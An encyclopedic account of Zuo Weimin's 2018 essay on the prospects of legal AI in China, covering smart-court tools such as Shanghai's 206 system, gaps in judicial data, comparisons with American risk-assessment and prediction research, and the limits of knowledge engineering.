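# Zuo Weimin's 2018 essay on the prospects of legal AI in China

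## The essay and the court programme it examined

Legal AI (法律人工智能) is software that does legal work or helps with it, for example by finding earlier cases, checking evidence, drafting documents or predicting judgments. In 2018 Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University who works on criminal procedure, published "关于法律人工智能在中国运用前景的若干思考" ("Some Thoughts on the Application Prospects of Legal Artificial Intelligence in China") in the *Tsinghua University Law Journal* (清华法学), volume 12, number 2, pages 108 to 124. Chinese courts were already carrying out the smart court (智慧法院) programme, an official effort to digitise their work and add AI tools to it. Zuo asked how far such tools could go in Chinese legal practice.

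Zuo wrote the essay on legal AI as an empirical researcher who collects data on what courts do as well as interpreting statutes. In *迈向大数据法律研究* ("Towards Big-Data Legal Research"), Zuo (2018) complained that colleagues mistook any large quantity of data for big data, and urged them to use statistics and machine learning properly while still mining small data sets. In *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, Zuo and Wang (2020) examined the courts' public database of judgments as a source for the same kind of research. Zuo therefore wanted court data and computation to work, even though he expressed doubts in the essay on legal AI.

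No copy of the essay's full text turned up, so this account relies on later works that cite it, none of which sets out its order of sections. The most useful is Sun and Lü's (2020) survey of the year's scholarship on legal method, *法治话语体系构建中的法律方法研究*, which credits Zuo with a list of four forms that legal AI had taken. Zuo's own *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold", 2019) cites the essay for a description of the risk-assessment tools that some American states use in sentencing, so the essay evidently covered foreign practice as well as Chinese. The tools' designers drew on decades of sentencing cases. The algorithm estimates the chance of a new offence within a set period from a defendant's place of residence, education, the criminal records of people close to them, and even whether they had travelled by plane before secondary school.

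### Legal AI, the law of AI, and two kinds of program

Zuo's essay is about court software, not the law that regulates AI. A program that finds earlier phone thefts for a judge is legal AI, whereas the law that regulates AI would decide whether a delivery robot's maker must pay if the robot carried off someone's phone. Chinese scholars do separate the two subjects, as Ma notes in the first footnote of *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, but in 2018 the journals published many articles on both. Sun and Lü's survey covers articles on court software as well as articles on whether an AI system could be a legal person and who is liable for harm that it causes through negligence.

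There are two ways to build a program for the café case. Yu (2024), in *法律人工智能新范式* ("A New Paradigm for Legal AI"), traces them to two old schools of AI research, one based on explicit symbols and rules and the other on patterns in data.

In a rule-based program, a programmer writes the law down as instructions. Article 264 of China's Criminal Law punishes theft of a "relatively large" amount with up to three years in prison, and provinces set the threshold for that between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan. If someone steals a phone worth 4,000 yuan, the program compares that value with the local threshold and returns the offence and the sentencing range. Anyone can trace the answer to the line that produced it. But if the thief returned the phone the next morning, the program ignores that unless someone wrote a line for it.

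Machine learning means building a model by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The programmer supplies thousands of decided theft cases, each with its facts and its sentence, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in a formula until its results are close to the sentences that judges passed. For the café case, the formula might return seven months. If past thieves who returned the goods got shorter sentences, the weights will reflect that even though nobody wrote a rule for it. The result is an estimate of what judges have usually done, and the weights are not the kind of reasons a judge has to give in a judgment.

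*法律科技的变革* ("The Evolution of Legal Science and Technology") describes Chinese legal technology as starting with expert systems, which apply legal knowledge entered by hand, and then moving to big data with machine learning. Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, came into use in legal work only after Zuo's essay.

Both kinds of program need the facts in a usable form. A judgment is free text, so the value of the phone may appear in the middle of a long sentence, in figures or in characters. Structured data puts the same information in fixed, labelled fields, such as "value: 4,000 yuan", that a program can use directly. Statutes, concepts and judges' know-how need similar treatment, called legal-knowledge engineering. It often produces a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relations between them. A graph for theft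 connects the offence to its elements (taking, someone else's property, value) and each element to the evidence that can prove it.

### The smart-court programme up to 2018

Chinese courts began to computerise in the 1980s. According to Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Observation"), this long meant office computers, linked information systems and the online publication of court information, and it hardly changed how judges decided cases. The ambition had grown by 2017, when Li and Tian (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, an English-language edition of a report on court computerisation, wrote of "informatization 3.0", whose core is the deep mining of judicial data.

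One motive for the programme was workload. *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (Caixin Global, 2017) reported that judicial reforms had cut the number of judges from close to 200,000 to 120,000, while the courts' yearly caseload grew from just over 12 million in 2013 to over 19 million in 2016. On those figures, the yearly load rose from roughly 60 cases per judge to roughly 160. The other motive was consistency. In December 2011 the Supreme People's Court published its first guiding cases, which lower courts are expected to consult, and lawyers began to confront judges with similar cases that had ended differently. This led to interest in similar-case systems (类案类判系统), which find earlier cases like the one before the judge to help courts decide similar cases the same way.

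China's top leaders supported bringing technology into the courts. Zuo records in his 2019 article that Zhou Qiang, president of the Supreme People's Court, promised in 2016 to actively promote AI in the judicial field. On 9 July 2017 Xi Jinping called for combining judicial reform with modern technology. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, whose general aim was to give China a first-mover advantage in AI. Its short passage on smart courts calls for a data platform that joins trials, personnel, data use, public disclosure and monitoring, and for AI in collecting evidence, analysing cases and reading legal documents. This would mean using AI throughout a court's work, a much bigger undertaking than giving judges a better search engine.

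Courts turned to technology companies to build the tools. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court's publishing house launched Faxin, a platform it had developed with the Beijing data company Gridsum to pick out the laws and guidelines relevant to a case. Shanghai's high court worked with iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, and by June 2018 iFlytek had a joint cooperation agreement with the high courts of Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. Shanghai's courts had a trial-support system of 35 subsystems by October 2017, according to the high court's president, Cui (2017), in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*.

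Meng Jianzhu, then head of the Communist Party commission that oversees courts, prosecutors and police, told a reform conference in October 2017 that these systems would not replace the independent judgment of judicial personnel.

### Four forms of legal AI

The list that Sun and Lü take from Zuo's essay consists of digitised case information, intelligent case-handling assistants, systems that predict and supervise judgments, and uniform electronic evidence standards. Digitised information is more an input to AI than AI itself, and an evidence standard is a legal document until someone builds software based on it. Much of what passed for legal AI in 2018 was therefore digitisation or preparation for AI.

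Courts first digitise case information in their own management systems. Li and Tian describe an online court in which every step of a case, from registration through trial to enforcement, takes place and is recorded in the system. The public part of this effort is China Judgments Online (中国裁判文书网), the Supreme People's Court's database of judgments. It opened in July 2013 and held more than 36 million documents by late 2017, according to Caixin Global, though many judgments were never published there.

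Case-handling assistants draw on such records. Gridsum worked with Beijing's intellectual property court to build one that finds comparable cases and calculates the typical compensation per song in copyright disputes, such as those over unlicensed songs in karaoke bars. Beijing's high court adopted one called Judge Rui (睿法官), which Yang cites in *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析* as an example of the search for efficiency. Shuai (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, mentions two more from Chongqing and says that such assistants offer fairly standardised models for decisions and procedure. Some judges who had similar-case tools complained about the results.

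Researchers had taken prediction further than the courts had. In an example from Tsinghua University's slides (2018), the input is a plain account of the facts, in which a defendant smothers a man with a pillow, beats him with a thermos cup, slashes him with a kitchen knife and leaves with his phone, and the victim survives. The output is the relevant articles of the Criminal Law (including those on attempt and on intentional homicide), the charge of intentional homicide, and a sentence of ten years' imprisonment with loss of political rights. The Tsinghua researchers' model, TopJudge, links these three tasks because a judge does too. The charge depends on which articles apply, and the sentence depends on both. Lawyers also saw a use for such predictions, and Conventus Law (2018) told parties litigating in China that predicted outcomes would help them manage the risk of a lawsuit.

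Inside a court, a prediction can also serve as a check on the judge. If the model predicts a ten-year sentence and the draft judgment gives four, a supervisor can ask why. Even without predictions, digital records make this kind of oversight easier. Fan describes a move from supervision before and after the trial to supervision throughout it, with the procedure divided into visible steps and every action by the judge recorded. Fan worries that judges observed in this way drift towards a merely formal uniformity. The third form is therefore in some tension with Meng's assurance about independent judgment, because a tool that only advises the judge may still provide information to the judge's superiors.

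The fourth form involves evidence standards. *证据标准的具象维度与实践纠偏*, an article on the dimensions of evidence standards, describes an evidence standard as the minimum evidence that a case must have before it may go to trial. This differs from the standard of proof, which governs whether the court may convict. To make evidence standards uniform and electronic, officials write the standard for a type of case, then engineers turn it into a data model and embed the model in a computer system that police, prosecutors and courts share. The best-known attempt is the 206 system.

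### How the 206 system works

The 206 system is Shanghai's AI assistant for criminal cases. On 6 February 2017, Meng Jianzhu and Han Zheng, Shanghai's party secretary, visited the city's high court and told it to write software for the "trial-centred" reform of criminal procedure. The project's number, 206, matches the date. The reform, a party decision of 2014, was meant to ensure that evidence was really tested at trial, so that courts would not convict people on the basis of a weak police file. The court began a trial run of the system on 3 May and demonstrated it at a national conference on 10 July. Caixin Global, citing the official *People's Court Daily*, reported that the team had 64 legal professionals and 215 technicians.

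As legal groundwork, the team chose 18 offences in seven categories and wrote checklists of the evidence each requires. Cui explains that every offence has a separate list for each stage of a case: opening the case, arrest, the end of the investigation, the prosecutor's review, and trial. The lists differ because evidence that justifies an arrest may not be enough for a trial.

The café theft, with invented details, shows the sequence. A police officer loads the file, which holds scanned statements, photographs and a valuation of the phone. Character recognition turns the scans into text. Language software then extracts the people, places, times and objects, and works out who took what, from whom, and when. Next the system compares the file with the checklist for the offence and the stage, and alerts the officer if the valuation is missing. It also checks each item for defects, such as a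 missing signature on a record of seizure, and then compares the items with one another. If a witness puts the suspect in the café at nine but the camera shows him leaving at seven, the system warns of a contradiction.

The officer can fix the file before it goes electronically to the prosecutor, whose stage has its own list. The file then goes to the court, where the system can also suggest similar cases, offer a reference point for the sentence and generate documents. The three authorities, which do not include the defence, all work on one platform. Cui counts this as a success because it removed long-standing barriers to sharing information. Liu (2022) argues in *司法人工智能*, a case study of the system, that AI which strengthens the public authorities in this way risks upsetting the balance between the sides in a criminal case.

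Cui calls deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, the system's "core engine". But his own description suggests that the software uses machine learning to read the evidence, then checks it against lists of rules that lawyers wrote. The two parts can fail separately, since the software may misread a statement, or read it correctly but apply a list that omits something.

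The system's learning component depends on past cases. By the end of June 2017 its databases held 16.95 million records, including about 16 million judgments and only 9,012 entries in the case library. These are the builder's own figures for the size of the databases, and they are little evidence of how often a warning is right. The number of cases also varied widely by offence. The developers had around 36,000 Shanghai theft trials from 2012 to 2016 but found only 591 homicide trials in five years. A person close to the project told Caixin Global that a machine needs at least tens of thousands.

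## The claim that Chinese legal AI was overhyped

Zuo compares what officials, companies and scholars promised from legal AI with what judges got from it. By this standard, legal AI was overhyped if talk and official backing outpaced practical use. The claim is about China at the time of the essay, and it could stop being true if the tools improved.

Zuo's claim that Chinese legal AI was overhyped differs from two stronger claims, that legal AI cannot work and that courts should not use it even if it does, perhaps because a defendant cannot question a program. Li Zheng (2020), in *人工智能与事实认定* ("Artificial Intelligence and Fact-Finding"), comes close to the first of these for present technology, arguing that a program can learn that quarrels and killings often go together but not that anger leads from one to the other. Suppose a judge in Sichuan searches for similar phone thefts and gets back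 only judgments from Henan. A critic of hype, like Zuo, asks why the court promoted the tool before loading it with cases from elsewhere. Someone who doubts the technology expects it to miss the similarities that matter even with every case loaded, and someone who opposes it on principle does not want the judge to consult it at all. In "Hot and Cold", Zuo writes that China has the potential to overtake Western countries in more areas of legal AI, though he doubts that every application will succeed.

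### What the 2018 essay argued

Zuo's essay criticised both research on legal AI and the technology's use in courts. In a passage that Li quotes, Zuo calls the research lively but still at a pioneering stage, without a deep grasp of how the technology was being used or where it was going. *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on what AI can and cannot take over from judges, cites the essay for three faults in judicial AI: too little application, concreteness and actual effect. These faults can occur separately. A court may own a tool that its judges never open, or announce "AI-assisted sentencing" without settling which offences that covers. Judges may also use a tool every day and decide cases no faster or more consistently than before.

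Zuo thought scholars had hardly begun to study legal AI in use, so their excitement was not good evidence that it worked. The remaining evidence was the courts' own record, which was thin and did not justify the excitement either. This argument does not depend on a limit to what computers can do, and a court could answer it by producing a tool that judges use and that improves their work.

Zuo noted in the essay that American scholars had long argued, sometimes philosophically, over whether machines could or should replace human judges. *Human Judges* presents AI as the judge's assistant, suited to technical and supporting tasks, and credits it with some success where the technology is mature, as in turning speech into text. The paper cites Zuo only for the shortcomings, but the four forms of legal AI that Sun and Lü take from his essay also fit an assistant's role, since all four leave the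 decision to a judge.

### "False heat" and "real cold"

Zuo made the complaint more sharply a year later in "Hot and Cold", writing that the heat around Chinese legal AI was mostly "false heat" (虚热) and the cold in practice was basically "real cold" (真冷).

To show how excited scholars had become about legal AI, Zuo searched for "law" and "artificial intelligence" in CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic work. He found 10 to 15 papers a year before 2016, and fewer than ten in many years, then 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017. But the count covers much more than enthusiasm for court software. Zuo sorts the research into work on how AI will change the legal system as a whole, on whether an AI system could be a legal person, and on what AI means for fields such as criminal and company law. One paper he cites proposes three punishments for intelligent robots: deleting their data, altering their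 programs and destroying them permanently. The count therefore supports his complaint that scholars wrote about AI without looking at how courts used it, but it is much weaker evidence that they oversold the courts' tools.

Officials' claims are plainer evidence of overselling. In October 2017, five months into the 206 system's trial run, Cui wrote that AI might transform human society as the industrial revolution and the internet had. Zuo, who had reviewed projects for the science ministry, was astonished by how much money was going into them. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, report that applicants in China filed more than half of the 933 legal-technology patents registered worldwide in 2018. Patents don't show that judges use the technology, however, and Chen and Li describe their own survey of court technology as covering functions "performed—or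 at least advertised".

Zuo's evidence that legal AI had disappointed in practice came largely from judges. In a city that he calls only "C city in S province", some judges told him that their court's similar-case system did not find precisely matching cases, drew its cases from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and had many cases from certain years but none from others. Many judges had to use a company's search platform on the outside internet instead. Some judges in Jiangsu's lowest courts said that they did not use the province's "smart trial" system, which officials had promoted as a success. For Shanghai's 206 system, Zuo relied on a 2017 article by another legal scholar, Liu Pinxin, who found that the system mainly reviewed the form of evidence and had difficulty assessing its substance. It could detect that a record lacked a signature, for example, but would have more trouble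 judging whether the witness was telling the truth.

Zuo does not say how many judges he interviewed or how he chose them. "Some judges" in Jiangsu could mean three or three hundred, so their answers cannot show how common non-use was. The complaints about the similar-case system are stronger evidence because they concern the contents of a database. If a search for recent local cases returns old ones from Henan, one careful user can establish the fault. But these complaints cover only one city's system, so they cannot support a conclusion about the whole country. Login records, or a test in which judges rated results without knowing which system produced them, would have been much more informative.

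The word "cold" also doesn't quite fit the judges who turned to commercial platforms. They wanted software that finds similar cases, and they preferred the commercial versions to the court's. Chen and Li describe other tools that people used, including Xiao Fa, a robot that explains legal terms to the public in a child's voice and was placed in over a hundred courts. Its maker also ran an online legal-advice platform that reportedly received more than 30,000 requests a day. Zuo's evidence therefore best supports a narrower claim, that some of the prominent systems courts had built for their own judges were disappointing them.

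Zuo attributed legal AI's limited progress in practice partly to gaps in data and technology, but he blamed much of it on a shortage of people with the right skills. The best AI specialists went to internet companies or finance, and few chose law. Chinese legal scholars mostly asked how to regulate AI and seldom knew enough statistics to study it. At a European conference on empirical legal research, he had seen both old professors and newcomers spend a full day on statistical training before the sessions began. He proposed bringing statisticians and computer scientists into law schools and teaching legal AI there, which he said would change the schools' "genes".

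### The comparison with the United States

"Hot and Cold" compares China's record with that of the United States, where Zuo saw less government promotion and more solid results. He called the Western heat "real heat" (实热). He attributed the difference in promotion to public attitudes, saying that Western publics associated AI with films like *The Terminator* and worried about rights, while many Chinese people saw it as a tool to serve them.

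Some of Zuo's American examples do involve courts. The 2018 essay described sentencing tools, and courts in several states also used risk assessment on a considerable scale when deciding on pretrial release or parole. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whom one such tool, COMPAS, had rated high-risk, challenged its use. He lost in the state's supreme court in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Zuo guessed that the justices were not yet confident about AI in court. Being used does not in itself make these tools a success, and Loomis complained that COMPAS was neither objective nor neutral.

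Much of the remaining evidence comes from research. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that Zuo cites, used machine learning on more than 150,000 felony cases. By Zuo's account, release decisions based on the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by 25% with no rise in crime, or cut crime by 20% with the same number in jail. These estimates assume that courts follow the algorithm, but judges may ignore its advice. Nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have offended if released, so researchers in any such study also have to infer this from similar defendants who went free. Zuo draws a similar estimate from a study of prosecutors' decisions in New Orleans from 1988 to 1998, that the risk of reoffending would be 5 to 9% lower if officials used the model.

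Daniel Katz and colleagues (2017) built a model to predict US Supreme Court decisions. Zuo reports that it got 70.2% of about 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of about 240,000 individual votes right, compared with 66% for legal experts. The model was tested on cases from 1816 to 2015, all of which had already been decided. Its accuracy also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. If a court reverses two of every three rulings it reviews, someone who knows no law can be right 67% of the time by always guessing "reversed". Even an excellent forecast would be more obviously useful to a lawyer deciding whether to appeal than to the justices, who do not need a prediction of their own votes.

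The contract test resembles court work even less, because it used confidentiality agreements, which are short, standardised documents with no disputed facts or conflicting witnesses. LawGeex, which sells contract-review software and so had an interest in the outcome, worked with law professors to compare its program with 20 experienced lawyers on five agreements. Zuo, who took the result from a *Daily Mail* article, reports that the program was 95% accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers were 85% accurate and took 92 minutes.

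Zuo judged Chinese legal AI by users' complaints about working systems, but American legal AI mostly by researchers' and companies' results. American judges might also have complained if he had asked them. He counted ROSS, a legal research program sold to American law firms, in the United States' favor, but the commercial platforms that Chinese judges preferred did not improve his assessment of China. If one compares only the tools that courts were using, the United States was still ahead, but by less than Zuo described. Some American courts used predictions of reoffending, whereas Chinese courts, he wrote, had basically no tools in use that could predict judgments.

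### What courts and prosecutors use now

China has since acquired tools much like the American ones. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes a system in Yuncheng, Shanxi province, that scores suspects on 60 indicators to help prosecutors decide whether to detain them. Shanghai's high court developed a similar system with 32 indicators. Courts in Suzhou go further in simple cases, using software to extract the facts and draft the judgment for a judge to confirm.

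Yet much of Guo and Yang's account would have been familiar to Zuo in 2018. Most regions are still running pilots, and there is no common standard for evaluating the tools. Courts and prosecutors use AI mainly for preparatory and administrative work, such as transferring files, pointing officials to the relevant law and generating documents. Guo and Yang also find no data clearly showing that AI assesses detention, sentence reduction or parole more accurately than officials do. Stephen Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* nonetheless reports the Supreme People's Court as saying that AI plays a role in every verdict. That claim is consistent with Guo and Yang's account if a "role" includes finding a statute or formatting a document.

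The 206 system has changed more. Wu and Lin (2026), who used data from Shanghai's prosecutors in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, expect the city to use the system in all its criminal cases. It now recommends a sentence based on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment and whether the victim has forgiven them. Prosecutors may show its prediction to a defendant when negotiating a guilty plea. Cases handled with it took 23% less time, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations made with it, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

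This is much better evidence of use than anything available in 2018, and the complaint that legal AI was too little used no longer fits Shanghai. It is harder to tell whether the system improves decisions. Prosecutors may use it more readily in routine cases, which would finish sooner and cause fewer disagreements anyway. Judges can also get a suggested sentence from the system, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree because they saw similar numbers, even if those numbers are wrong. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors had great difficulty departing from a recommendation once they had seen it. They add that defence lawyers, who have no access to the system, often do not know it is in use. These worries arise because people rely on the tool, which is nearly the opposite of Zuo's complaint about Jiangsu.

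Elsewhere the reported gains are mostly in speed. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that an AI drafting system at Hainan's high court cut the time spent on written judgments by 70%. A faster draft saves a judge time only if checking it takes less time than the system saved, and speed does not show whether the judgment is sound.

Official statements about legal AI have become somewhat more cautious. The Supreme People's Court has had an AI platform for judges since December 2024, but Backer's *Smart Court, Smarter Party* (2025) reports that the term "smart courts" seems to have disappeared from the court's 2024 work report. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that work on AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently and that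 AI must keep an "assistive" role.

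## The limits of data, algorithms and legal-knowledge engineering

Besides the shortage of skilled people, Zuo gave technical reasons why the courts' tools disappointed. In "Hot and Cold" he describes AI as essentially a predictive model that an algorithm builds from data. The data may misrepresent what courts do, and the algorithm may suit other fields better than law. A program also needs the law in a form it can use, which takes legal-knowledge engineering. The 2018 essay's wording on data survives in a passage Zuo quoted later that year, but his arguments about algorithms and knowledge engineering come from the 2019 article.

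### Missing judgments

In a passage he repeats in "Towards Big-Data Legal Research", Zuo points out that trial transcripts are not public and that courts have not fully turned them into data. Much of what police and prosecutors do, and of what courts do before and after a hearing, leaves no public written record. A program trained on Chinese court records therefore learns mostly from judgments, which come at the end of the process.

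More than 40 million judgments were online by 2018, but they may have been a small or uneven share of the total. Zuo cites figures for 2014 and 2015 showing that Shaanxi's courts published 78% of their judgments, Tibet's 15%, and the Supreme People's Court 46%. Courts in Sichuan, where he works, put 1.13 million documents online from 2012 to 2016 and closed 3.87 million cases, a ratio of 29%. The true publication rate was probably higher, because the closed cases include enforcement work and cases settled by mediation, which courts do not usually publish. Some courts also deleted passages from published judgments, often removing more than the parties' personal details.

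Zuo found that the public database of judgments was fairly complete for drunk driving but had too few judgments on officials' crimes and on administrative cases, in which citizens sue the government. He warned that a model built on this data could be systematically wrong.

In a hypothetical example, citizens bring 1,000 administrative cases and win 200 of them, or 20%. Courts publish 20% of the citizens' wins and 60% of their losses. The database then holds 40 wins and 480 losses, which makes the citizens' success rate appear to be 7.7%. A tool trained on it would estimate a 7.7% chance of winning for someone whose actual chance was 20%.

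More judgments would not help if courts published wins and losses at the same rates as before. With 10,000 cases, the database would show 400 wins in 5,200 judgments, which is still 7.7%. In general, if citizens win a share *p* of cases and courts publish wins at rate *a* and losses at rate *b*, the database shows a win rate of *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), which does not depend on the number of cases. If courts published 20% of both wins and losses from 1,000 cases, the database would hold only 200 judgments but would show the correct rate.

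Zuo suggested using Bayesian methods and the law of large numbers to check whether the published cases are representative. The law of large numbers can't do this, because more cases only bring the estimate closer to 7.7%. A Bayesian correction can work, but only if the researcher knows roughly how publication rates differ between wins and losses. In the example, someone who knew those rates could divide the 40 published wins by 0.2 and the 480 published losses by 0.6 to recover the 200 wins and 800 losses. Zuo's figures give publication rates by province, not by outcome, so they show that the database is incomplete but not whether it over-represents wins or losses.

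### Was China rich in judicial data?

Despite these complaints, Zuo wrote in "Hot and Cold" that China was slightly ahead of other countries in judicial data. It had the world's largest public database of judgments, and its courts were scanning decades of paper files. European courts generally did not put their judgments online. In the United States, at least 90% of felony cases ended in plea bargains, and juries gave no reasons in the rest. The two views are compatible, because China could publish more judgments than any other country and still not publish enough for a reliable model.

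China compares less favourably in the kind of data it has. The New Orleans study of reoffending, for example, used 280,000 cases from the prosecutor's office, not published judgments. Such records include cases that ended in plea bargains, and they can be matched with what the defendant did later, which a judgment cannot show.

Another 2018 article, *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对*, on the problems of building judicial AI in China, disagreed with Zuo, calling the total amount of judicial data too low. Police, prosecutors and courts each had their own databases, and secrecy prevented them from sharing freely. Even within one office, some employees could not see all the data. The article counted the data a developer could get, which matters more for building a tool than Zuo's count of the data that existed.

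### What a judgment leaves out

A complete set of judgments would still omit much of how judges decide. Zuo thought that the decisive information was often in internal reports on the trial and in the discussions of the judges hearing the case and the court's adjudication committee (a panel of senior judges that decides difficult cases). He also suspected that the reasons given in a judgment might not be the real ones, because political and social considerations could have influenced the decision. If a court is lenient with a factory owner to protect local jobs but cites the owner's remorse, a program trained on the judgment will give remorse too much weight.

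Courts that build their own tools can partly answer this objection, because they hold internal files that scholars and companies cannot see. Those files would help with unpublished judgments and written reports, but less with the discussions, which Zuo describes as largely unwritten, and not at all with motives that nobody recorded.

Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so a program can easily extract the number of defence lawyers by searching for fixed phrases. Voluntary surrender, which can reduce a sentence, is harder to extract. Zuo notes that a judgment may never use the legal term for it (自首) and may say instead that relatives delivered the suspect to the police. A keyword search would miss the surrender, and a sentencing model could not account for the lighter sentence. Old paper files added another source of error. A researcher at a project review told Zuo that software could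 read scanned documents with over 80% accuracy. If that meant 80% of individual characters, and errors were independent, the software would read a four-digit sum correctly only 41% of the time.

Well-structured data can also mislead. Zuo observes that officials choose the columns in court yearbooks to suit their own management goals and sometimes change the definitions from one year to the next.

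Public access to judgments has worsened since Zuo's essay. Courts uploaded about 19 million documents to China Judgments Online in 2020 but only about 10 million in 2022, and from 2021 they also removed some existing ones. In January 2024 they opened a national database of judgments on their internal network. A separate library of selected cases opened to the public the following month with a few thousand entries. Selected cases show how the Supreme People's Court wants a rule applied, but not how often courts apply it that way. Outside developers are therefore worse off than in 2018, while courts can still use their own files. Lin Tao's 2025 paper *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* describes China's AI training data in general as insufficient, low in quality and scattered, partly because of limits on the use of public data.

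### Why a prediction is not a legal reason

Zuo wrote in 2019 that most of the technology on the Chinese legal market was general-purpose and took too little account of the particular features of law. He gave no example, but searching for similar cases illustrates the problem. Suppose two judgments each describe a man who picks up a phone worth 4,000 yuan from a café table and walks out. The first man knows that the phone belongs to someone else, and the second mistakes it for his own. A general method that compares wording may rate the two texts as nearly identical, although only the first man is a thief. A method made for law would have to give the clause about the mistake more weight than all the shared details.

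Even with better matching, an estimate of what judges usually do would not be a legal reason. A legal reason has to connect the sentence to a rule and to the facts that satisfy it. If judges have been harsher on migrant workers than on locals, an accurate model will predict a longer sentence for a migrant worker, but no judge could properly give that prediction as a reason for the sentence.

The difference also matters when the law changes. Suppose a province raises its threshold for criminal theft from 2,000 to 3,000 yuan. A programmer can update a rule-based system by changing one number. A model trained on older cases will still classify a 2,500-yuan theft as a crime because, as Yu points out, it cannot account for a legal change that its training data do not reflect. Someone has to retrain it, and at first there are few new cases to use.

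Written reasons are useful to the losing party because an appeal court can check whether the cited article applies and whether the evidence supports the finding, and can overturn the judgment if not. It cannot do this with a bare number. The reasons are useful in this way even if they were not what moved the judge, so the point holds even if judges are opaque too, as a defender of prediction can argue. Zuo's own suspicion about unstated motives supports that argument, and he wrote in "Hot and Cold" that the New Orleans algorithm was more objective and fair than prosecutors' subjective judgment.

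The American sentencing tools that Zuo described in the 2018 essay show how opacity can harm defendants. Defendants who see only their score don't know what to dispute. If they knew the factors and their weights, they could correct a false entry or argue that one factor, a childhood plane trip, reflects their parents' income. Publishing the formula would solve this for a simple points system, but it would do much less for a deep network, whose result depends on so many weights that even the developers can't tell from them why the network produced it. Ma therefore calls for remedies against algorithmic decisions as well as openness about them.

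Predicting judgments remained difficult for some time after Zuo's essay. Cong, Wang and Zhu (2022) wrote in *Insights into Dataset and Algorithm Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence for Law* that AI was efficient in contract review and smart courts but still faced challenges in predicting judgments.

### Building a knowledge graph for theft

Knowledge engineering offers a way round some of these problems, because a program that follows explicit links between legal concepts can show its steps. A small graph for the café theft might look like this:

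| Concept | Relation | Linked concept |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | requires | taking another person's property |
| Theft | requires | intent to keep it unlawfully |
| Theft | requires one of | value above the local threshold, pickpocketing, or another listed form |
| Taking | has as evidence | camera footage, witness statement |
| Value | has as evidence | official valuation, purchase receipt |
| Voluntary surrender | may reduce | the sentence |

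A lawyer has to settle every row, and the third can be difficult. Chinese law punishes pickpocketing whatever the value of the goods, and defines it as stealing something the victim is carrying in a public place or on public transport. A phone in a coat pocket qualifies, but lawyers can disagree about a phone lying on the table beside its owner. Whether the program needs to check the phone's value depends on the answer. Courts may also halve the provincial value threshold for someone previously convicted of theft. Each of these points needs another link, and someone must revise the links whenever the law changes. The 206 team started with 18 of the more than 400 offences in Chinese criminal law.

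According to Yu, the programmer of a hand-built system must also tell it which rules are relevant to which situations, and as these instructions pile up the system becomes slower and more expensive to correct. Such systems could still be useful in a limited field. In 1993, Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University developed a criminal-law expert system that could look up the law and reason about individual cases. The 2018 article on judicial AI's problems reports that more than a hundred courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted the system.

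Zuo reported in 2019 that people still built most graphs by hand, from the top down. The obvious way to speed up the work was to have software build them from the bottom up, using legal texts, but he said this approach had made no real progress. His source was a 2018 paper by Wang Lusheng on the technical obstacles to developing judicial big data and AI. Wang had also commented on drafts of Zuo's articles, so their accounts were not entirely independent.

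Zuo does not explain why automatic construction had stalled, but the theft graph suggests a reason. A program that counts which words occur together will find "phone", "café" and "camera" close to "theft" in many judgments. The phone is the property taken, the camera footage is evidence, and the café is usually irrelevant. The program can sort them correctly only if it already contains the elements of theft, which the graph was supposed to supply. It must also match different phrases for the same concept, as with surrender.

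Chiou Wen-tsong (2020), in *第二波人工智慧知識學習與生產對法學的挑戰*, gives a reason to think that much of this manual work is unnecessary. Chiou, a legal scholar in Taiwan, argues that machine learning can learn even tacit know-how, which experts use but cannot easily put into words, if the examples are broad enough. But the model may also pick up the experts' bad habits, irrationality and mistakes. The work shifts from writing down the law to finding good examples, which brings back the problems with the data.

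Either route needs people who understand both law and computing. Zuo complained that technical experts often misread what legal researchers wanted and lacked judgment on basic legal questions, which slowed their work together. An engineer may not realise that it matters whether the phone was in a pocket, while a lawyer may not know that the program cannot determine this. Ji Weidong, in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argument in the Age of AI"), likewise holds that deep learning needs legal experts to take part and supervise, and asks lawyers to organise their background knowledge so that computers can process it.

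### What large language models change

Large language models have largely removed the difficulty of reading free text. If a suspect's relatives brought him to the police, a model can identify this as a possible surrender even when the text does not use that word, and record it in a labelled field. Courts already rely on this ability, for example in Suzhou's drafting software.

Progress on knowledge graphs has been more uneven. Qiu, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *专家知识数据化与文科智能*, on turning expert knowledge into data, worked through China's Personal Information Protection Law, dividing the task by how much expertise each part needed and how regular its wording was. Software can handle fixed sentence patterns and label legal terms once experts have written a dictionary that records, for example, that two expressions both mean "disclose". But Article 32 requires compliance with any other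 law or regulation that restricts the handling of sensitive personal information, without specifying which ones. For such clauses, the team proposes that software analyse the judgments citing the article and suggest links, which a legal expert then checks and completes.

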